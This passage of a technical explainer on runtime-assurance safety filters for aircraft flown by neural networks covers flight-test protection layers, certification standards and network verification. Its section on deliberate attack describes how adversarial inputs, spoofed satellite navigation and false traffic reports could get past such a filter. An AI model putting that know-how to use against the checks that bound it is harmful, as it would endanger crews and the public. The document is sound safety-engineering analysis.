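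The analysis also covers updates to the geofence during the flight, which the crew may need to make as conditions on the test range change. A new fence has to take effect while the safety pilot is flying, and the system must alert the pilot immediately if the fence is not feasible. The team debated where to check that the aircraft starts far enough from the fence and the lead, and decided that the crew's interface should check this before sending anything to the RTA module.

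One requirement that needs more work is that the RTA module keep using the last command if the network stops sending new ones. This is harmless if the last command was to fly straight. If it was a roll rate of 30 degrees per second, holding it for three seconds would roll the aircraft by 90 degrees, and a filter that checks only separation and the geofence might allow it. A default command to level the wings would be safer in most situations, though not when the aircraft is turning away from the geofence.

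Hobbs and colleagues describe the requirements as early-stage. The analysis does not estimate how likely any scenario is, and it leaves designers to set the acceptable rates of missed dangers and false alarms. It is useful for finding failures that a proof about the filter would not cover.

### Safety trips and the safety pilot

Have Leash has two more layers of protection around the RTA module. One is the envelope monitor already built into the X-62A and the Learjet. When the aircraft exceeds a limit, such as one on angle of attack or load factor, a safety trip disconnects both the network and the RTA module and gives control to the pilot. These limits are narrower than the aircraft's own, so the pilot has room to recover.

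The safety pilot watches for anything the software does not cover. If another aircraft comes close, for example, the pilot takes control until it has moved away. The pilot also watches what the analysis calls soft safety constraints, desirable limits that the RTA module does not enforce. One is to stay at least 50 feet from the path the lead has flown in the last 60 seconds, to avoid its jet wash. Another is to close at less than 10 feet per second when the aircraft are between 100 and 300 feet apart.

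The pilot is a strong layer of protection but can lose sight of the lead aircraft, become distracted or lose consciousness in a hard turn. Hobbs and colleagues say that pilots should end the test if they become distracted, but distracted people are often slow to notice that they are distracted. Many of the other requirements also end with an alert to the pilot. That suits a flight test, but an operational aircraft without a pilot on board would need a different response in each case.

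### When the layers disagree

Suppose the RTA module banks the aircraft to 75 degrees to avoid a fence. The turn takes 3.9 g, and the monitor's limit is 4 g. A small gust could push the load past that limit, and the monitor would disconnect the RTA module in the middle of the turn that was keeping the aircraft inside the fence, with both layers working as designed. If the aircraft was still heading toward the fence and the pilot needed two seconds to resume the turn, it could get up to 320 meters closer.

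The remedy is to keep the RTA module inside the monitor's limits by some margin. The margin takes up airspace too, because reducing the turn from 3.9 to 3.5 g widens its radius from 699 to 778 meters at 160 m/s. Hobbs and colleagues leave open how large the margin should be and how hard it would be to build the monitor's limits into the filter.

A fixed order of authority settles disagreements about who controls the aircraft. In Have Leash, the pilot and the monitor can override the RTA module, which can override the network. The lead and the ground station can also stop the test, but the wingman's safety pilot has the final say on safety of flight. This order is clear, but it lets a disoriented pilot override a correct avoidance maneuver. If the RTA module had the final say instead, the pilot could not stop it when it was acting on bad data. Given today's evidence about these filters, the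 pilot seems the better choice to have the final say in a test flight.

The pilot also has to know which layer is in control. If the display shows the wrong status, the pilot may not realize that the selector has handed over the aircraft. Nobody could then be flying it for a short time, even though it has three controllers and two protective layers. The analysis identifies this display error as a way to lose control.

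### Failures with a common cause

Extra layers help less if one fault can disable several of them. Suppose the RTA module and the envelope monitor each fail on one flight in 1,000. If the failures are independent, both fail on one flight in a million. If a tenth of each one's failures come from a fault that disables both, such as a bad sensor, both fail on about one flight in 10,000, a hundred times as often.

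In Have Leash, the network, the RTA module and the monitor all receive the same position reports. If a report places the aircraft 500 meters farther from the fence than it is, the network may fly too close, the RTA module will approve the command, and the monitor will detect no problem with the angle of attack or load factor. Running the RTA software on two computers would protect against the failure of one, but both copies would make the same mistake if they received the same wrong position.

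Checking whether sensor readings are plausible catches some of these faults. For example, an aircraft flying at 160 m/s can't move 500 meters in a tenth of a second, so the check can reject a position reading that jumps that far. But a sensor that drifts slowly can pass such a check indefinitely.

The safety pilot can independently check the distance to the lead aircraft well by looking out of the window. A geofence is harder to check because it is invisible. The pilot has to judge the aircraft's position from landmarks or from a map display, which may use the same navigation data as the filter. Telemetry in the control room has the same weakness if it only repeats the position the aircraft reports. Tracking the aircraft with a ground radar would provide an independent check.

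### Deliberate attack

Hobbs and colleagues list a malicious actor taking control of the aircraft as a possible cause of each of the six hazards. However, they assume an uncontested test environment, so they do not work out how to resist an attack.

An attacker can target the network with an adversarial input, which is an input changed slightly and deliberately to cause a large error in the network's output. For instance, an attacker might alter what a camera records so that the network commands a turn toward the geofence. The filter's guarantee still holds if the filter has its own correct position data, because the guarantee covers any desired command.

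The filter limits only the harms its constraints describe, so an attacker could still waste fuel, ruin the mission or hold the aircraft against the geofence.

An attack on the filter's input data is more serious. Suppose someone transmits false satellite navigation signals that make the reported position drift away from the true one at 1 m/s. After ten minutes, the aircraft could be 600 meters outside the fence while every reported position is inside it. At each update, the filter would compute that the aircraft is safe, which would be correct for the reported position. A larger buffer only delays the violation, because the error keeps growing.

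An inertial navigation system tracks position by measuring acceleration and rotation. It does not depend on outside signals, so it can expose a false signal that shifts the position quickly. But a good aircraft system typically drifts by about one nautical mile per hour, or 0.5 m/s. A false shift at about that rate would look much like normal drift, and after half an hour the error could exceed 900 meters. Detecting it would take another source, such as radar or a comparison of the ground below with a map.

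Collision avoidance also lets an attacker steer the aircraft with false traffic reports. Suppose an attacker reports a nonexistent intruder approaching from the right at 30 m/s. To maintain separation, the filter moves the aircraft left at about the same speed, and after about 33 seconds the aircraft reaches a geofence one kilometer away. The filter then can't both keep the aircraft inside the fence and maintain separation from the reported intruder. Authenticated messages or onboard radar could help, but a filter that ignored every unconfirmed report would also ignore some real aircraft.

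### Dangers outside the constraints

The filter enforces only the constraints it is given. A filter that enforces separation and a geofence will not prevent a stall unless the designers add a limit for it, and a hard turn away from a fence makes a stall more likely. Stall speed grows with the square root of the load factor, so an airplane that stalls at 70 m/s in level flight stalls at about 138 m/s in a level turn at 3.9 g. At 130 m/s it cannot make that turn, even though a model that assumes zero angle of attack allows it.

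The rapid loss of speed in some X-62A tests adds to this danger. Auto GCAS does not start a recovery when the speed is too low or the angle of attack is too high, and it warns the pilot of low speed. If a network-controlled aircraft has no pilot to warn, the filter or another layer has to preserve enough speed for the backup.

The models also omit fuel, so a loiter circle proved safe indefinitely is safe only until the aircraft runs out of it. If a network keeps commanding the aircraft toward a waypoint outside the geofence, the filter may hold the aircraft inside until it has too little fuel to return to base.

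The filter also does not check whether the network's goal is sensible. In Have Leash, someone might enter the wrong position for the wingman to take beside the lead. If that position is inside the geofence and far enough from the lead, the RTA module will not stop the network from flying there. Hobbs and colleagues therefore require a person to check the chosen position, for example with a checklist.

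## Could such a filter be certified?

Certification is a regulator's formal finding that an aircraft meets its safety requirements. A filter could make an aircraft flown by a neural network easier to certify, because most of the evidence would concern the filter. No authority appears to have certified a neural network paired with such a filter yet. As of October 2026, the main civil standard for machine learning on aircraft was still a draft and did not cover networks trained by reinforcement learning.

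### The argument for certifying the filter

Regulators demand more evidence for software whose failure would do more harm. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, published in July 2024, describes five design assurance levels, A to E, which correspond to failures that are catastrophic, hazardous, major, minor or without effect on safety. Software normally needs level A if an error in it could crash the aircraft.

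Under DO-178C, the usual standard for airborne software, engineers trace each piece of code to a requirement and test until they have exercised all of it. Cofer (2020) explains in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* that the aim is to show that the software does what the requirements specify and nothing else. Neither step works for a neural network. Engineers cannot trace its weights to requirements. Exercising all of its code is easy but pointless, because the code is little more than a loop of multiplications, and computing a single command runs nearly every line.

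The certification argument therefore assigns level A to the filter and a lower level to the network, because the filter corrects the network's dangerous commands. ARP4754A, the industry guideline for developing aircraft systems, allows this if the two parts are independent. For a catastrophic failure, the part with the lower level normally still needs at least level C. Full independence is hard to claim when the filter and the network use the same position reports.

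### Is the filter easier to verify?

The filter's arithmetic is the easy part to certify. With a single barrier, the closed-form solution has one branch, and engineers can determine in advance how long it takes to run.

A quadratic program is harder because most solvers repeat a calculation until the answer is accurate enough, and the number of repetitions varies. A flight computer can solve a small program in a fixed time by trying every combination of constraints that could determine the closest safe command. With three commands, each combination has at most three constraints. Five safety conditions and an upper and lower limit on each command make 11 constraints, which gives 232 combinations, including the one with no constraints. With the 300 safety conditions along a simulated backup path instead of five, there are about 4.8 million combinations, too many to try at every control step.

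Engineers could avoid certifying the larger solver to level A by checking its answers. Checking one command against 306 inequalities requires about 900 multiplications and always takes the same time. If the answer fails the check or arrives late, the module sends the backup command, as the quadrotor software by Llanes and Coogan does when its optimization problem has no solution. Only the simulation, the check and the backup maneuver would then need level A.

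The rest of the filter is harder to verify. Engineers need evidence for its safe set, aircraft model and position data. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues state in *ASTM F3269* that the protective components must meet the assurance level that the function they guard would otherwise have needed. The filter therefore reduces the amount of software that must meet the highest level required, but does not lower that level.

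Cofer asks whether monitors and backups can be simpler to verify than the network. For a geofence they probably can, since the filter needs only a map, a few measurements and a model of how the aircraft turns. But if the filter has to use camera images to find other aircraft that do not broadcast their position, it may need a neural network of its own, which would also be hard to verify.

### What ASTM F3269 requires

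The uncrewed aircraft committee of ASTM International, a standards organization, published the first standard for RTA in 2017. The current edition is F3269-21, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021). It was written for uncrewed aircraft, but parts of it may apply to crewed ones.

The standard calls the unverified part the complex function. Four verified components surround it:

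- an input manager, which checks incoming data
- a safety monitor, which looks for signs that the aircraft will leave its safe state
- one or more recovery functions, which provide an alternative command
- a switch, which passes on the command from the source that the monitor selects

A designer has to work out in which states this protection is available, meaning that at least one monitor can detect the danger and at least one recovery function can deal with it. For example, if the monitor works from 100 to 250 m/s but engineers have verified the backup turn only from 130 to 200 m/s, the aircraft must stay within the narrower range. This is similar to requiring the aircraft to stay in a control invariant set, although the standard does not use that term or prescribe a method of proof.

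Several other requirements address problems from the simulations and flight tests.

| Requirement in F3269-21 | What it means for a geofence filter |
|---|---|
| Account for delays from sensor reading to completed recovery | Reserve room for late data, computing time and rolling into the turn |
| Prevent harmful jumps when the command source changes | Make sure the handover to the backup turn does not jolt the aircraft |
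| Detect and handle failures of the protective components | Decide what flies the aircraft if the filter stops |
| Give the recovery function only checked data | Check the network's command before the filter uses it in a calculation |

ASTM also recommends setting an acceptable false alarm rate and warns designers not to use RTA to make up for a poorly designed controller.

One of the standard's examples is a ground collision avoidance system like Auto GCAS, in which the pilot is the unverified function. Nagarajan and colleagues describe another, an uncrewed cargo aircraft from the German Aerospace Center. If the aircraft breaches its geofence, the RTA system ends the flight to keep it from flying over a populated area. Ending the flight is a much cruder recovery than turning, but it is easier to verify and may be acceptable for a cheap aircraft over empty land.

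### Does a filter count as a switch?

The standard requires the output to come from exactly one source at all times, either the complex function or a recovery function. A safety filter seems to break this rule because its output depends on both the network's command and the filter's correction.

An exact projection filter can still fit the standard. The monitor checks whether the network's command satisfies the barrier condition. If it does, the switch selects the network; otherwise, it selects a recovery function that calculates the closest safe command. The aircraft receives the same commands as it would from the original filter. The recovery function needs the network's command, so that command has to go through the input manager first. The standard allows this route when the monitor watches the network directly.

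Near a geofence, such a switch might alternate between the desired and projected commands many times per second, which ASTM advises designers to prevent. The alternation should do little harm here, because the two commands are equal at the moment of switching.

Blending and the smoothed filter fit less well. Both change nearly every command, so their output almost always has two sources.

A designer could solve this by counting the whole filter as part of the complex function and placing a simple monitor behind it, which would switch to a backup maneuver only if the filter's command failed a check. The filter would make most of the corrections smoothly, and the certified guarantee would come from the switch. This adds a component, but engineers could improve the filter without certifying it again.

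The working group understood RTA more broadly than the standard's wording on switches. Nagarajan and colleagues, who helped revise the standard, define RTA as either switching to another algorithm or bounding the first algorithm's output. ASTM also expects users to adapt the architecture. A regulator could reasonably accept an active filter, but the applicant would have to argue for it.

### A compliance argument for a barrier filter

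Rowanhill and colleagues worked out what such an argument might look like for a military aircraft. They examined two sections of the US military's airworthiness criteria, MIL-HDBK-516C, and found two criteria that would be hard to satisfy for a neural network by the usual methods. One requires evaluating whether the software contributes to hazards, and the other requires a plan for verifying every function of the system.

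Their solution is an assurance argument, a tree of claims in which evidence supports the lowest claims and those support the ones above. The top claim is that the combined system is safe even when the network sends an unsafe command. It rests on the claims that every command passes through the filter and that the filter sends only commands that satisfy the constraints. Those claims depend on a reliable algorithm that finishes in time, and on correct barriers that the filter can satisfy at the same time.

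For the barriers alone, an applicant would need approved constraints, a reviewed derivation, limits on wind and other disturbances, known delays, and simulations of normal flight, unusual conditions and extreme cases. The applicant would also have to confirm the simple aircraft model with a more detailed simulation. The full argument requires 51 pieces of evidence, although the paper's breakdown by type adds up to 55. The largest group is proofs and mathematical analysis, with 11 items.

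Rowanhill and colleagues did not collect this evidence for an aircraft, so their result is a plan for verification, and no one has yet shown that a real filter can pass it. The plan also only partly satisfies the first criterion, because the filter prevents only the hazards its constraints describe. They did not have time to analyze the handbook's section on control behavior, where the load factor overshoots on the X-62A might matter most.

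The definition of a safe command also leaves out some difficulties, because it assumes that the aircraft carries out the command correctly and remains under the system's uninterrupted control. An actuator overshoot violates the first assumption, and a safety trip mid-turn violates the second. Other evidence would have to cover both cases.

### Switching in practice

NASA and the FAA also sponsored a study of whether RTA could replace part of the usual development process. *Run Time Assurance as an Alternate Concept to Contemporary Development Assurance Processes* (Peterson, DeVore and colleagues, 2020) applies RTA to a hypothetical electric vertical-takeoff aircraft. Highly automated software controls flight and propulsion, and the RTA system switches to simpler software when a violation is imminent. The study lists the assurance work for this design and for a conventional one, and compares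 their advantages and disadvantages. The comparison has only limited relevance to a barrier filter because the design switches between two complete controllers.

Cofer's team at Collins Aerospace built a working example based on the 2017 edition of F3269. A neural network used camera images to estimate an aircraft's distance from the centerline of a runway or taxiway, and a controller steered by that estimate. Three monitors estimated the same distance using satellite navigation, inertial sensors and a conventional image-processing algorithm. A selector chose the most reliable estimate, and another component ordered the aircraft to continue, slow down or stop.

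To provoke errors, the team trained the network badly. They trained one version only on morning images and had it steer at four in the afternoon, and trained another only on afternoon images and had it steer at noon. The monitors intervened both times to maintain safety. Slowing down first gave the network and the monitors time to improve their estimates, which avoided some unnecessary stops on the runway.

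The team automatically generated the selector and the component that ordered the stops from formal specifications, along with proofs that the software was correct. This shows that engineers can produce strong evidence for certifying the logic around a network. But the demonstration took place on the ground, where an aircraft can stop, so it did not test the hardest part of the geofence problem. A fourth monitor checked whether the network's input resembled its training data. Engineers would have to update that monitor whenever they retrained the network on new data, whereas a barrier filter could stay the same.

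### Where regulators stand

The FAA considers its existing safety rules adequate for networks that engineers train beforehand and then freeze, but it has no accepted way to show that such a network complies. For now, it works out the criteria for each project with the applicant, starting with less critical systems. In 2024 it estimated that internationally agreed methods for highly critical systems might be possible between 2027 and 2029.

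The FAA roadmap treats RTA as a research topic and raises three questions about it:

1. Did the designers build the evaluation model correctly?
2. If the backup system can guarantee safety, why not use it all the time?
3. How confident can a regulator be in that guarantee?

The second question is easy to answer for a geofence filter. A half-turn keeps the aircraft inside the fence but cannot complete a mission. The other two questions are harder, and concern the same models and assumptions that make up much of Rowanhill and colleagues' evidence list.

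The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) classifies AI partly by how much control people keep. Level 1 AI assists people, Level 2 AI acts under human oversight, and Level 3 AI can operate with little or no human intervention. A network that flies an aircraft without a pilot would belong to Level 3, but EASA's March 2024 guidance covers only Levels 1 and 2.

EASA followed it with a proposed regulation in November 2025. According to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation*, the proposal covers supervised and unsupervised learning and leaves reinforcement learning for later. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September 2026 that the agency had not yet responded to public comments. In June 2026, EASA released a draft of new guidance that addresses reinforcement learning and Level 3.

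The main industry standard in preparation is called ARP6983 at SAE International and ED-324 at EUROCAE, the European organization for aviation equipment standards. SAE International and EUROCAE's presentation *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) limits the first issue to supervised learning, to networks that do not change in service, and to level C or below. The first ballot produced about 1,800 comments, and the standard missed its planned publication date of June 2026. According to EUROCAE's *WG-114* page, the new target is December 31, 2026, and an analysis of the gaps for reinforcement learning is expected by June 2027.

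| Document | Status in October 2026 | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| ASTM F3269-21 | In force | Permitted inside the RTA architecture |
| FAA roadmap | First version, July 2024 | No accepted method for showing compliance |
| EASA proposed regulation | Awaiting responses to comments | Left for later |
| EASA guidance, third issue | Draft | Included |
| ARP6983/ED-324 | Draft | Left for the second issue |

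These limits make the filter more valuable. A network that could cause a catastrophic failure on its own would need level A, far above the limit in ARP6983/ED-324. If a certified filter reduced the requirement to level C, the network would be within that limit, but the first issue of the standard still wouldn't cover a network trained by reinforcement learning. Engineers might get around that by using supervised learning to train a second network to copy the first. It is uncertain whether the copy would be acceptable, because they would still have to justify the examples it learned from.

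*Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (2026) develops a safety argument for a more critical (level A) system, which lines an aircraft up with the runway. The argument uses the Overarching Properties, a framework from NASA and the FAA for judging whether a system's intended behavior is right, whether the system implements it correctly, and whether anything else it does is harmless.

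### Verifying the network itself

The alternative to filtering a network's commands is to prove that the network itself behaves safely. The best-known test case is a set of 45 networks built for ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for drones. Each network takes five numbers that describe the drone and an intruder, including their speeds and the distance between them. It scores five options: no action, a weak or strong left turn, and a weak or strong right turn.

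In 2017 Katz, Barrett and colleagues published Reluplex, a program that can prove statements about such networks. They used it to prove that if the intruder is directly ahead and approaching, the network never advises taking no action. The proof covers every combination of inputs in a defined region, which testing could only sample. Reluplex also found inputs that violated some other statements, which gives engineers specific errors to fix.

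The proofs are possible because each hidden unit either passes on its weighted sum or outputs zero. For any fixed choice of which units output zero, the network is a linear function that ordinary algebra can check. But each ACAS Xu network has 300 hidden units, so there are up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Reluplex rules out most of them without examining each one, though its proofs still took from minutes to more than a day. Newer programs finish most of these proofs within minutes, but the worst-case running time still grows exponentially with the number of units.

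A larger obstacle is that these statements describe one command, but staying inside a geofence depends on thousands of commands in sequence. Each command moves the aircraft, which changes the network's next input. At 50 commands per second, a network issues 30,000 in a ten-minute flight.

A program can compute the whole range of possible states from one step to the next, but it usually has to overestimate that range to keep the calculation manageable. At ten steps per second, overestimating by 5 percent at each step would turn an uncertainty of 10 meters into about 1.3 km after ten seconds, and the program could no longer establish whether the aircraft stays inside the fence. Better methods reduce this growth, but Rowanhill and colleagues still considered direct verification of complex network controllers immature in 2023. Any proof also applies only to one set of weights, so engineers have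 to repeat it after retraining.

### Using both

Engineers can prove that a filter will keep an aircraft inside a fence indefinitely, since they only have to show that each safe state leads to another. A proof about the network itself can cover dangers that the filter's constraints omit. For example, engineers could try to prove that the network never commands more than 1.5 g when the aircraft is close to its stall speed. They could also prove that a small error in the measured position never causes a large change in the roll command, a property that would reduce the chatter seen in the quadrotor tests.

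The filter makes these proofs easier too, because the network has to behave well only in the states that the filter permits.

Evidence that the network rarely sends dangerous commands also lowers the reliability required of the filter. Suppose the goal is at most one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. If the network sends ten dangerous commands per hour, the filter may miss only one in ten billion. If the network sends one in 1,000 hours, the filter may miss one in a million. Showing with 95 percent confidence that the network meets this lower rate takes about 3,000 flight hours without a dangerous command. A network that had to meet the whole target alone would need three billion. The calculation assumes that the network and the filter fail independently, so a position error that affects both could invalidate it.

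Regulators may be able to give credit for both kinds of evidence. Nagarajan and colleagues cite earlier work by Hook and others on small-aircraft autopilots, which found that engineers do not have to treat the guarded controller as a complete black box and can count any assurance work already done on it toward the safety case.
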